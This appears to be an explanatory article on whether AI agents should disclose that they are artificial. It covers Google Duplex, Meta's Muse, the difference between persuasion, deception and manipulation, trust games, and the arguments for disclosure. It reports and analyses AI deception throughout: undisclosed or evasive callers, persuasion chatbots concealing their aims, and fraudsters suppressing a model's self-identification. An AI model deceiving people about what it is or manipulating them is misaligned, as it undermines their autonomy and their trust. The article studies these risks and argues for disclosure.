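# Disclosure of artificial identity by AI agents that talk with people: trust, cooperation and the risk of manipulation

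## What it means for an AI to disclose what it is

Identity disclosure means telling a person that they are dealing with an AI system. A company can do this with a label on a chat window or a notice at the start of a phone call, and the system can also do it in its own words. Disclosure mattered little in practice when people could easily recognize a machine by how it sounded. Most of the cues they relied on are now gone, and the European Union and California legally require some kinds of disclosure.

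Much of the public argument over disclosure began with Google Duplex, a voice system that phones businesses on a customer's behalf. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) announced the system in May 2018 with recordings of real calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. Speech recognition software turned the other person's words into text. A neural network trained on anonymised phone conversations used that text, the history of the call and the details of the booking to produce a reply, which a speech synthesiser read aloud. Duplex could handle only a few narrow tasks. Its engineers added "hmm"s and "uh"s to the voice to smooth the transitions between sounds and fill processing time. They also sometimes lengthened the pause before a reply, because a short wait after a complicated sentence felt more natural.

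Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played the recordings at the company's developer conference, and the audience cheered. Meyer (2018), in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, objected that the people who had answered the phone apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that the assistant was "pretending to be human", and singled out the "ummm" and "aaah" as meant to deceive. Two days after the announcement, Google replied that it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in". Montgomery, in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, asked whether this meant a statement that an AI was calling, a warning that it might record the call, or something else, but Google would not say. The question was reasonable because the original announcement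 had promised only to be clear about "the intent of the call", and a restaurant host can know why someone is calling without knowing that the caller is software.

By late June, Google had settled on wording for Duplex to disclose that it was automated. *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) describes a demonstration for reporters in which one call included the line "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." In *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service*, a Popular Science reporter played the host at a Thai restaurant, said the voice sounded a little weird, and asked whether it was a human or a computer. Duplex replied that it was an automated Google service calling for a client, and the booking went ahead.

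In practice, disclosure on Duplex calls was less clear than in the demonstration. In November 2018 The Verge Today (2018) reported on a call recorded by VentureBeat in which the caller said "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded" and never mentioned automation. This may have been a broken promise, but Google also used human callers for Duplex. When New York Times reporters tested the service in May 2019, Google told them that about 25% of Duplex calls began with a human caller (*Google’s Duplex uses AI to mimic humans (sometimes)*, as run by The Sunday Guardian). A missing announcement is therefore weak evidence that a machine was speaking.

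In one of those test calls, a waiter took a booking from a man with an Irish accent who, when someone asked if he was a robot, laughed and said "No, I'm not a robot." Google confirmed that the caller was a human who worked in a call centre, but Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) still cites the exchange as a case of Duplex denying that it was a machine.

Duplex is still in use. Google announced on 20 November 2026 that it had built the technology into Tasks in Gemini, the part of its AI assistant that runs errands. According to *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026), each call now opens with a notice that an automated system is calling from Google.

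### Four situations, and three ways to disclose

In these calls, the AI could handle its identity in four ways. It is disclosed if the call opens with the words "automated booking service". It is undisclosed if it books a table and nobody raises the subject, as in the recordings from the conference. It is evasive if the host asks "Are you a robot?" and it replies "I'm calling from Google for a client", which is true but doesn't tell the host whether the caller is an AI. If Duplex had answered "No, I'm not a robot", as the call-centre worker did, that would have been an identity denial.

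It is worse for an AI caller to evade a question about what it is than to say nothing when no one asks, even though neither involves a false statement. An evasive reply withholds information that the host has shown they want, while a host who never asks may not care who is calling.

What counts as asking also needs a definition. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, separates identity queries from role queries. "Are you a human?" is an identity query, because a system cannot truthfully be both a human and an AI. "Are you a maths tutor?" and "Are you my girlfriend?" are role queries, because an AI can play either part and answer yes without contradicting what it is. The paper also treats "Are you a woman?" as a role query. That choice is open to dispute, because a person who asks it on the phone and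 hears "yes" will very likely conclude that a human is speaking. The paper accepts only an explicit acknowledgement, such as "Yes, I'm an AI assistant", as a proper answer to an identity query.

Gausen and colleagues also sort disclosure into three channels. Interface labels are notices from the company running a service, such as "AI Assistant" above a chat box or a spoken message at the start of a call. Provenance tools are marks in the content itself that software can check, such as watermarks in synthetic audio or cryptographic signatures. The third channel is the model's own statement about what it is, which it may volunteer or give when someone asks.

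Each of these channels relies on different people and fails in a different way. A company that builds on someone else's model can leave the label off, and users who see the same label every day stop noticing it. A watermark has to survive compression and format changes, and it helps only people who have the detector and can interpret the result, so it would not help a waiter answering the phone. A model can say what it is without a screen or extra software, but its answer depends on how the developer trained it and, in the version that Gausen and colleagues favour, on the user thinking to ask. Stanford HAI's proposed "shibboleth rule" would combine two of the channels by requiring any autonomous AI to identify itself on request with a cryptographic token that also encodes which product it is.

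### Deception, manipulation and persuasion

Critics of Duplex spoke of deception, while others worry more about manipulation. Deception and manipulation differ from each other and from persuasion. An agent that sells gym memberships by phone could use any of the three.

An agent that persuades gives a person reasons they can weigh. For example, it might say, "The annual plan is $300 and the monthly one is $40, so the annual plan is cheaper if you stay eight months or more." The customer can check the arithmetic and judge how long they are likely to keep the plan.

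Deception is causing a false belief on purpose, through a statement, an omission or the way something is designed. Saying "This is the last place at that price" when there are plenty left is deception by statement.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. For example, an agent might say to a customer who wants to cancel a membership, "You told me your children were proud of you for starting. Do you really want to tell them you gave up again?" Even if everything the agent says is true, it is manipulating the customer by making them feel guilty, which has no bearing on whether the membership is worth the money.

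Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why. One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising to do. This would exclude guilt trips, emotional blackmail and nagging, which all leave the target able to deliberate. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed instead that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their account fits gaslighting and the exploitation of cognitive biases well, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly because the target usually notices them. It could be revised to require that the intention is hidden, even where the influence is obvious. Under the definition given above, concealment is common in manipulation but not required.

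Some cases near the border with persuasion are hard to judge. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, though both figures state the same fact. The surgeon has to choose one wording, but a surgeon who chooses it for its effect is steering the patient by something other than the fact. The same is true of an AI system that has learned which wording gets people to agree.

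Whether an AI discloses what it is does not by itself determine whether its influence is honest, manipulative or deceptive. An undisclosed AI that correctly calculates the price of a gym membership has given honest advice, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on who did it. An AI that introduces itself as an AI can still try to make the customer feel guilty for not joining. Hiding its identity does harm when that identity is part of the reason it gives the customer. "I was in your position last year and this plan got me through it" is a reason to choose the plan only if the speaker has a body and had that experience. An undisclosed AI that says this deceives the customer about the very thing they are relying on.

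Whether Duplex deceived anyone in 2018 depends on Google's purpose in designing it. The calls played at the conference contained no false statement about identity, so a charge of deception has to rest on omission and design. Scott Huffman, the Google vice president in charge of the assistant's engineering, told reporters, "We're not trying to trick people", and explained that people would hang up on an early, stilted prototype. He said the success rate rose with each step the engineers took to make the voice more natural. This is Google's best defence of the "um"s, but the rising success rate does not show whether people stayed on the line because the conversation had become less awkward or because they no longer realised that they were talking to a machine.

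### Authenticity and trust

Authenticity is the match between what a system presents itself as being or feeling and what it actually is or feels. Authenticity of identity concerns whether the speaker is a person, and is best kept separate from authenticity of feeling, which concerns whether the speaker cares as it says it does. A call-centre worker who reads "I'm so sorry to hear that" off a script is authentically human but may feel nothing. A companion app clearly labelled "AI" presents its identity accurately, but if it says "I missed you today", the label doesn't establish whether it did. Similarly, under the scheme that classifies "Are you my girlfriend?" as a role query, a truthful system can answer yes without telling the user whether it feels affection.

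A person can also be presented as an AI. Meta did this in September 2026 with Muse, its personal AI agent, which can phone businesses for its users. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report published by KSL, found that Meta had contractors quietly place some of the calls in a test on its own employees. Staff objected that private information meant for software could reach strangers in a call centre. A Meta vice president conceded that starting without proper disclosures "was a miss", and the company suspended the feature.

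Meta had turned to human callers because businesses hung up on its AI, Muse. One employee tried to have Muse call an insurance company and reported that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI." Some of Meta's tests indicated that human callers could succeed 95% to 98% of the time, a higher rate than the AI's. The insurer's staff may have had good reason to hang up, or they may have cut off a competent caller with a legitimate request. Judging their decision requires separating whether they trusted the caller from whether the caller was trustworthy.

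Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a partner, and trustworthiness is how far the partner will do what the person relies on it to do. Trust calibration is how closely trust matches trustworthiness. In June 2018, Duplex completed about four in five of its calls without human help. A user who expected that rate was well calibrated on that point. One who never checked whether the table had been booked trusted it too much, and one who refused to use it because "those things never work" trusted it too little. Calibration also depends on the task, since the same user might be right to trust Duplex with a dinner booking but wrong to trust it with a medical question.

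Disclosing that an agent is an AI can change how much a person trusts it without changing how trustworthy it is. Whether the person's trust becomes better calibrated depends on what they believe about machines. Gausen and colleagues worry about people who place unwarranted trust in an AI's advice or give it sensitive information because they do not know it is an AI. Disclosure would be a useful correction for them, but for someone who thinks every automated caller is a scam, disclosure could push trust further below what an honest booking service deserves.

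### Two games that measure cooperation and trust

Asking people how much they trust a machine measures their opinions. To observe their behaviour, experimenters often have them play a game for points or money, and two games are common in this field.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table below gives typical payoffs, with Player A's first in each cell.

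| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, but they would get 3 each if both cooperated. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone acts selfishly.

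In a single round, trust alone does not make cooperation the better choice, because a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate still earns more by defecting. Repetition can change this. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again after it, and each round has a chance *d* of being followed by another. Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *d*) on average. Defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Steady cooperation therefore earns at least as much as defecting at once when *d* is one half or more. In a repeated game, then, a player's best choice can depend heavily on what sort of partner they believe they have.

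In the trust game, an investor starts with 10 units and chooses how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then returns as much or as little as they like.

| Investor sends | Trustee receives | Trustee returns | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

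A purely selfish trustee returns nothing, and an investor who expects that sends nothing, so the pair misses a possible gain of 20 units. The amount sent is a rough measure of trust and the share returned is a measure of trustworthiness, so the game measures both quantities that calibration compares. An investor who sends *x* and gets back a share *s* of the tripled sum ends with 10 + *x*(3*s* − 1), so sending is profitable when *s* is above one third. An investor who expects a quarter back from a partner that would have returned half keeps the money and ends with 10 units, when sending it all would have left 15.

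Both games suit the study of disclosure because the experimenter can change what a player believes about the partner without changing the payoffs. Talal Rahwan's team had nearly 700 online volunteers play the prisoner's dilemma against humans or bots, an experiment that Intagliata connects with the Duplex affair in *Bots Outperform Humans if They Impersonate Us*. Half the time, the researchers told players the truth about their partner. The rest of the time, they told players that a bot was human or that a human was a bot. This let them separate the effect of how the partner played from the effect of what the player believed the partner was.

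The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate, give or trust because they believe their partner is a machine. The games measure the size of this penalty better than its cause. An investor may send a machine less because they don't trust it to return any of the money, and that distrust may or may not be warranted. The investor may also not care whether a machine ends up with anything, and evidence of the machine's good record wouldn't change that.

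## The arguments for disclosure and the objections to them

Even if a company's machine is honest and useful, the company has a reason not to disclose that it is a machine if doing so would trigger the machine penalty. Supporters of mandatory disclosure therefore have to show how it benefits people. They have offered four main arguments, about hidden influence, consent, accountability and trust between strangers. All four combine moral claims with testable claims about how people and machines behave.

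### How the rule developed

The earliest of the well-known proposals was about robots and came from a retreat in September 2010. Two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held it for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science. The group put five principles online in 2011, and they later appeared in an academic journal as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). The principles address the people who design, sell and use robots, because the group regarded a robot as a tool that cannot be responsible for anything.

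The fourth principle is that designers should not exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group was thinking of companion toys such as robot pets. Once an owner is attached to one, the manufacturer could claim that it has needs and charge the owner for meeting them. The group did not mind a robot giving an impression of intelligence, as long as people could "lift the curtain" and find out what it was and perhaps what its maker had built it to do. They found this principle the hardest of the five to word, and they left open how people would get this information, whether by scanning a bar code, searching a register or some other way.

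According to Bryson's *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), the participants, not the research council, demanded that users not be deceived. The academics among them largely agreed that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma and people's eagerness to identify with them. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) considered the fourth principle a step in the right direction but wanted a fuller account of what counts as deception, since people in the field disagree about whether social robots deceive anyone.

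In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) proposed a law that would require designers to make an autonomous system hard to mistake for anything else, and require the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another AI. If a buyer sent a bot to negotiate the price of a car, for example, the dealer's bot would have to identify itself so that the buyer's bot could distinguish it from a human dealer. The title refers to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine could be tested by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation, and to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle.

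Walsh asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether it was a computer, and it replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." Few people would have taken Siri for a human in 2015, but Walsh thought an evasive answer on millions of phones set a dangerous precedent. He also admitted that the Locomotive Act was a good model only in part. It restricted cars more than safety required, which benefited the railways, and Parliament withdrew the red flag rule in 1896. Walsh wanted to keep the idea that the public deserves a warning until society has adjusted to a new technology, and he accepted that society might later repeal a law on AI too.

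Stanford HAI's shibboleth rule of 2021 would require an AI to identify itself only when someone asked. The proposal opens with a debt collector who knows everything about a person's finances, shows no sympathy and keeps repeating the same unattractive repayment options. Learning that the collector was a bot with a fixed set of options, not a hostile human, might calm the debtor, who would also learn that pleading was pointless.

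### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The victim may lose money, but the authors think the deeper harm is to autonomy. People who know that someone is trying to sway them can take that into account. They can discount what they hear, look for the other side of the case or end the conversation. They can do none of this about an influence they have not noticed. Applied to undisclosed AI, the argument runs as follows:

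1. People can guard against an influence only if they know about it or could easily find out. (Empirical)
2. People who do not know that they are talking to an AI are missing something about its influence that they would have guarded against. (Empirical)
3. It is wrong to deprive people of the chance to guard against an influence on their decisions. (Moral)
4. Therefore, an AI that tries to influence people should disclose what it is.

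Nobody can examine every influence, so people rely on assumptions that usually hold. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet doesn't need to study psychology to know why it is there. Similarly, someone chatting with a stranger may assume that the stranger has a human's patience and memory. In online poker, making that assumption about a bot can be costly. As Walsh points out, bots never tire, calculate odds accurately and can track how each opponent has played, and most poker sites ban them. Players already know that their opponents want their money, but they may not know that one of them is a machine. A player who learned this could leave the table.

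In many other conversations, people need to know the speaker's motives, which an "AI" label does not reveal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

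This experiment is good evidence that an identity label cannot substitute for disclosing a purpose. It is weaker evidence that identity labels are useless, because 98% to 99% of the participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so the label told them almost nothing new. The experiment could not show how people react when they believe they are talking to a human and then learn otherwise. The objection that labels leave motives hidden is therefore correct, but it is a reason to disclose more. The EPSRC group had already suggested that people should be able to find out what a robot is for.

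Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, disputes the theory behind the argument, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. He thinks that influence can be manipulative even when it is not hidden, as with many guilt trips. He also thinks that some hidden influence is not manipulative, such as what a nurse does during an operation without the patient noticing. Klenk explains why the theory is attractive. If people can see an influence and willingly go along with it, it is hard to say what was wrong with it. If they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. The theory avoids this dilemma by requiring manipulation to be hidden. A defender of the theory could use the same reasoning to argue that someone who sees through a guilt trip and gives in anyway either had no real choice, which is coercion, or acted on a bad reason.

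Klenk argues instead that manipulation is careless influence, meaning roughly that the manipulator does not care whether the influence gives its target good reasons. An AI's influence can be careless in this sense whether or not the AI is labelled as one. But even if some manipulation is not hidden, the case for disclosure holds as long as people find some influences harder to resist when they do not know their source.

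A critic could also object that if everything an AI says is true and relevant, people have nothing to guard against, so it doesn't matter that the message came from a machine. This is right about information that people can judge on its own, and Walsh accepts that readers may not need labels on computer-generated stock tables and weather maps. In conversation, though, people take a great deal on trust, and what they know about the speaker helps them decide how much to believe. True statements can also mislead when someone has selected them for effect. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. A participant who knew the goal could ask which facts the chatbot had left out.

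### Consent and who is listening

People decide what to say partly by who is listening. Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, builds an argument about consent on this:

1. A decision is not fully a person's own if it rests on a false belief about something material to it. (Moral)
2. Whether the listener is human is material to what people reveal and how they behave. (Empirical)
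3. People who talk with an undisclosed AI often believe that it is human. (Empirical)
4. Therefore, undisclosed AI takes away some of people's control over their own decisions, and they are owed disclosure.

Marchegiani borrows the idea of materiality from the British law of informed consent. A fact is material if a reasonable person in the same position would take it into account. She adds a test of intention, under which a false belief matters if it leads people to do something other than what they mean to do. Someone who wants to go to Oxford and boards a train to Cambridge by mistake has not done what they intended. If the train does go to Oxford, their false belief that it continues to Manchester doesn't matter.

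Marchegiani's main example is a user called Smith, who reports a spam post through a help chat without realising that an AI is replying. Smith is polite because she does not want to hurt anyone's feelings, and she answers questions about how she uses the site. Marchegiani argues that people share information with a human partly because humans forget details and can use judgement about what to keep private. Smith's politeness and openness both depend on her mistaken belief that she is talking to a human. Marchegiani compares this to the "hi mum" scam, in which a fraudster texts a parent, poses as their child, claims to have lost their phone and asks for cab money.

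The comparison overstates Smith's loss. The parent would never have sent the money if they had known who was asking, but Smith would probably have reported the spam anyway, and she might have been just as polite out of habit. A company can also store a chat with a human employee, so she may be wrong to expect either a human or an AI to forget what she said. The argument is much stronger when someone reveals something they would have told only a human. A woman who describes a miscarriage to someone she believes is a nurse may want another person to hear it, in which case an AI does not give her what she wanted, even if its medical advice is perfect.

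What people owe a listener also depends on whether it is a person or a machine. Hanging up on a salesperson mid-sentence may be rude, but today's sales bots have no feelings to hurt. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that chatbots imitate human conversation without the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires, and that treating them like moral agents can offend a person's own dignity. Disclosure would only partly address this worry, because people tend to attribute human qualities to chatbots, and Van der Rijt and colleagues think companies design chatbots to encourage this.

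*AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* (2023) makes the related proposal that an AI system should invite only as much emotional and moral concern as its moral standing deserves. "I'm an AI" is currently a good enough reason not to worry about hurting the speaker's feelings, but that would change if later systems had feelings that mattered.

Role-play is the clearest exception to the consent argument. Someone who asks an AI to play a ship's captain knows they are talking to an AI, so they are not deceived. Walsh allowed that AI systems posing as humans might make interactive fiction more engaging. But consent covers only the user who gives it, and only while they understand that an AI is playing a role. Walsh's five-year-old daughter had a doll that answered questions through Siri, and he was not sure she fully understood that the answers came from a smartphone.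 He had similar concerns about people with dementia.

Gausen and colleagues would let an AI stay in character until the user asks what it is, but it can be hard to tell when the user means the question. "Are you human?" might be a line in a detective story or a question from someone who has become confused. Gausen and colleagues rejected using a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always end the role-play, because inexperienced users would not know it, an English phrase would serve speakers of other languages badly, and attackers would know exactly which input to train a model to ignore. It seems better for the AI to answer truthfully whenever it is in doubt, because a false answer could harm a confused person much more than a brief loss of immersion would harm a player.

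### Someone to answer for what is said

The argument from accountability starts from the possibility that an AI gives harmful advice or makes a promise that nobody keeps:

1. When someone suffers harm from what an AI says, a person or company should answer for it. (Moral)
2. The AI itself cannot answer for it. (Legal)
3. People who do not know that they dealt with an AI, or whose AI it was, often cannot find out who is responsible. (Empirical)
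4. Therefore, an AI should disclose both that it is an AI and who is responsible for it.

The EPSRC group's fifth principle was that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues noted that Britain at the time kept a register of who was responsible for each car but did not require owners to register their dogs or cats, and they thought the rule for cars suited robots better. A register would let people stop a robot that was causing harm and seek compensation. The designer and the user might share the blame, but an injured person would know whom to contact first.

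This argument also supports naming the company responsible for the call. If a caller says only "I'm an AI", the listener has nobody to complain to. Naming a company that can answer for the call solves this problem, even when the caller is human. Gemini's calls now open with a notice that an automated system is calling from Google, which covers both points. The company's name provides most of the accountability. Knowing that the caller is an AI matters most when people are relying on the speaker's own stake in telling the truth. A human financial adviser who lies may lose a licence or go to prison, but an AI faces neither penalty, so people can rely on its assurances only as far as the company is willing to stand behind them.

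For an AI that learns and adapts, Stanford HAI's cryptographic token would include a fingerprint of the AI's ownership and training history. This could help an investigator trace behaviour that the original developer had not foreseen. Cardiff University's *Philosophical foundations for chatbot regulation* proposes a simpler approach, which is to make companies liable for whatever their AI systems say. But liability could also give people a reason to pose as bots. Stanford HAI suggests that human callers might do this to escape blame, and asks how anyone would stop them from producing fraudulent tokens.

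### Trust between strangers

Hidden influence and lost consent harm the person in the conversation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that undisclosed AI also harms people who never speak to it. His May 2023 essay in *The Atlantic* called AIs that pass as human "counterfeit people", and Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces long passages from it. Counterfeit money cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it and makes other shopkeepers suspicious of genuine notes. Dennett thought that counterfeit people would similarly make humans less willing to trust each other, and that the damage would be enormous even if people learned reliable ways to expose them.

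jmason.ie's *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2026) quotes the BBC journalist Tom Chatfield, to whom Dennett described releasing such AIs en masse as "social vandalism". Chatfield explains that convincing fakes endanger the whole business of assessing other people's claims and experiences together. Gausen and colleagues expect a similar effect on individuals, who may become suspicious by default and have to spend mental effort on every conversation. The argument can be set out like this:

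1. People have to trust many strangers whose honesty they cannot check. (Empirical)
2. If machines that pass as human exploit this trust, people will trust all strangers less, including honest humans. (Empirical)
3. Disclosure would help people to tell humans and machines apart. (Empirical)
4. It is wrong to damage everyone's trust for private gain. (Moral)
5. Therefore, those who make and use AI systems should have to disclose them.

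Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist, and parts of it are. Dennett feared that counterfeit people would persuade humans to accept their own subjugation, but the argument about trust depends only on people being ordinarily cautious when they have reason to expect fraud.

Some readers at Daily Nous accused Dennett of contradicting his own philosophy. He was known for the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and aims when this helps to predict what it does. These readers asked why a chatbot is a counterfeit if it is useful to treat it this way. Other commenters replied convincingly that Dennett never held that everything with beliefs and aims is a person, and that a machine that really has beliefs can still pass itself off as something it is not.

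#### An invented example

Labels on machines could change the value of trusting humans. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a person gains 5 units by trusting an honest party and loses 20 by trusting an exploiter. If a share *e* of the parties are exploiters, trusting a random party is worth 5(1 − *e*) − 20*e*, or 5 − 25*e*, on average. This is zero when *e* is 20%, and above that it is better to trust nobody.

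Of 100 parties, 60 are honest humans, 25 are honest bots and 15 are exploitative bots. Nobody can tell them apart without a label.

| Who labels themselves | Unlabelled parties | Exploiters among them | Average value of trusting an unlabelled party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 15 (15%) | 1.25 |
| Only the honest bots | 75 | 15 (20%) | 0 |
| All the bots | 60 | 0 (0%) | 5 |

The 60 humans behave the same way throughout, but the value of trusting an unlabelled party can fall from 1.25 to 0 or rise to 5, depending on which bots label themselves. It falls to 0 when only the honest bots do, because exploiters then make up a larger share of the unlabelled group. One more exploiter would lower the value to about −0.26, and a sensible person would then stop trusting anyone without a label, including all 60 humans.

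#### Exploiters who ignore the rule

This partly supports the objection that bad actors will not comply. A fraudster willing to break the law against fraud will also leave off a label, and a rule that only honest companies follow could make honest humans look worse. People would not lose overall, because they could now safely trust the 25 labelled bots and gain 5 from each, but the benefit would have moved from unlabelled humans to labelled machines.

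A disclosure rule can improve on having no labels even if it misses some exploiters. If 5 of the 15 exploiters labelled themselves or gave up, 10 would remain among 70 unlabelled parties, and trusting an unlabelled party would be worth about 1.43, compared with 1.25 when nobody used labels. This gain depends on whether enforcement could reach that many exploiters.

Dennett wanted AI companies to be liable for any misuse of their products, and he wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled a watermark or passed along technology with the watermark removed. His model was the EURion constellation, a pattern that protects most of the world's currencies against counterfeiting. It can be defeated, but for almost everyone this is too difficult and expensive to be worthwhile. Phone and computer makers would have to cooperate by installing software that interrupts a fake message with a warning.

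Gausen and colleagues claim, more modestly, that a fraudster using an AI model trained to identify itself would have to risk the victim asking what it was, or spend time and effort suppressing the answer. Neither proposal would stop a determined criminal, but both would make a convincing fake harder to run.

#### Honest machines that lose business

When all the bots label themselves, the labelled group contains 25 honest bots and 15 exploiters. Trusting one of them loses 4.375 units on average, so a sensible person refuses them all. People then gain 300 units from the 60 humans, compared with the 125 they would gain without labels by trusting everyone. But they miss the 125 units they could have gained from the honest bots, whose owners lose business because of the exploiters.

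People who refuse these bots are acting on an accurate estimate of the group, not on prejudice. The remedy is more information about individual bots, such as who owns them and how they have behaved. If people could pick out the 25 honest ones, they could gain 425 units in total. Prejudice would mean refusing a machine even after seeing that it was reliable, and experiments have found that some people treat labelled machines worse than their behaviour warrants. More information about a machine's record might not change how those people treat it.

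Some owners of useful machines might conclude that the machines should hide that they are artificial. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) used a mathematical model to study whether helpful machines need to hide this. Simulated people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The simulated people copied the strategies of players who earned more, while a minority of artificial agents tried to make fairness profitable by accepting generous offers more often than low ones.

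In Cimpeanu and Stewart's simulation, when people did not know that the artificial agents were artificial, the population sometimes became fair, sometimes stayed selfish, and sometimes treated the agents fairly but each other selfishly. Cimpeanu and Stewart then varied the chance that people knew they were dealing with a machine, and let this knowledge change how they played. Under a wide range of conditions, the agents could still get the best results without deception. In a different game, where players decide whether to help each other, deception made it easier to steer people towards cooperation. The model can show that honesty need not make a machine ineffective, but because it has no real people in it, it can't show how often honesty and effectiveness conflict in practice.

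Even where hiding a bot's identity works, it gives cover to exploiters, because a missing label is no evidence of bad intent when honest companies routinely leave their bots unlabelled. If all honest companies used labels, an unlabelled bot would be suspicious once discovered. Disclosure can also increase trust. In Walsh's example, a driver who knows that an approaching car is autonomous can expect it to stop when the light changes. Stanford HAI suggested that disclosure could create pressure to keep AI out of some jobs and make "fully human" service a luxury, but also that people might come to prefer AI in other roles because it is tirelessly polite.

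The invented example favours labels because all its exploiters are bots. If 9 of the 60 humans and 6 of the 40 bots were exploiters instead, both groups would be 15% exploiters, trusting a member of either would be worth 1.25, and a label would not help people decide whom to trust. The argument from shared trust therefore depends on undisclosed machines being more likely than human strangers to exploit people. One reason to expect this is that a single fraudster with software could run thousands of conversations at once, but we would need evidence to know how many such systems people meet.

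### At the outset or on request

Walsh wanted an AI to identify itself at the start of a conversation, while the shibboleth rule and Gausen and colleagues' proposal call for disclosure only when someone asks. An opening notice informs people who would never think to ask, but it also reaches people who do not care, and it may deter some people from talking with an honest AI even when the conversation would have gone well. Disclosure on request spares users who want an immersive story, but it makes the person who knows least about the situation responsible for asking.

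Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious weakness in the most dangerous cases. In one kind of kidnapping scam, criminals clone a family member's voice and demand a ransom. A parent who hears their daughter crying on the phone is unlikely to ask whether she is an AI. Public campaigns could encourage people to ask more often, but a frightened parent may not remember the advice.

Whether an AI should disclose its identity at the start or only when asked also depends on why disclosure matters. If an AI reliably said what it was when asked, people could easily find out, so on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account its identity would no longer be hidden. But in practice, the better an AI imitates a human, the less reason people have to ask.

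Consent is a clearer reason for a notice at the start, because people make decisions as soon as a conversation begins. By the time Smith wonders who is answering her, she has already described how she uses the site. Accountability is a less urgent reason, because someone who discovers a problem a week after a call can still complain, as long as there is a record of who was responsible.

If every bot truthfully said it was a bot when asked, people deciding whether to trust a stranger could learn as much by asking as from a label. But they would have to ask everyone they met online or on the phone, including humans, and disclosure is supposed to prevent that kind of constant suspicion.

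A sensible rule would depend on who started the conversation. When an AI phones or messages a stranger, it should identify itself at once, because the stranger has had no chance to find out what is contacting them. Someone who opens an app they know to be an AI already has this information, so a truthful answer on request is enough. An AI that has given an opening notice should still answer later questions truthfully, since the person may have missed the notice or passed the phone to someone else. Cardiff University suggests a clearly non-human voice as an alternative to a notice, with the advantage that it would be audible throughout the call. Walsh imagined a recorded message that let callers press 1 to speak to a real person if they objected to the AI.

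Stanford HAI raises the harder case of an AI crisis counsellor that can help only if the caller believes it is human. An opening notice might drive away someone in danger, which is a reason to consider waiting until the caller asks. Lying to a caller who does ask is much harder to defend, because they have shown that the answer matters to them and may be using it to decide what to say next.

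## Whether people can tell when they are talking to a machine

Several arguments for disclosure, including Marchegiani's, assume that people often mistake an undisclosed AI for a human. Experiments with text chat mostly support that assumption, even when people are trying to identify the AI. The evidence on AI voices is more mixed.

### Judges who know that one partner is a machine

In the three-party version of Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then says which is the human. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. Interrogators know that exactly one of the two is a machine and can compare them side by side, advantages that people rarely have online.

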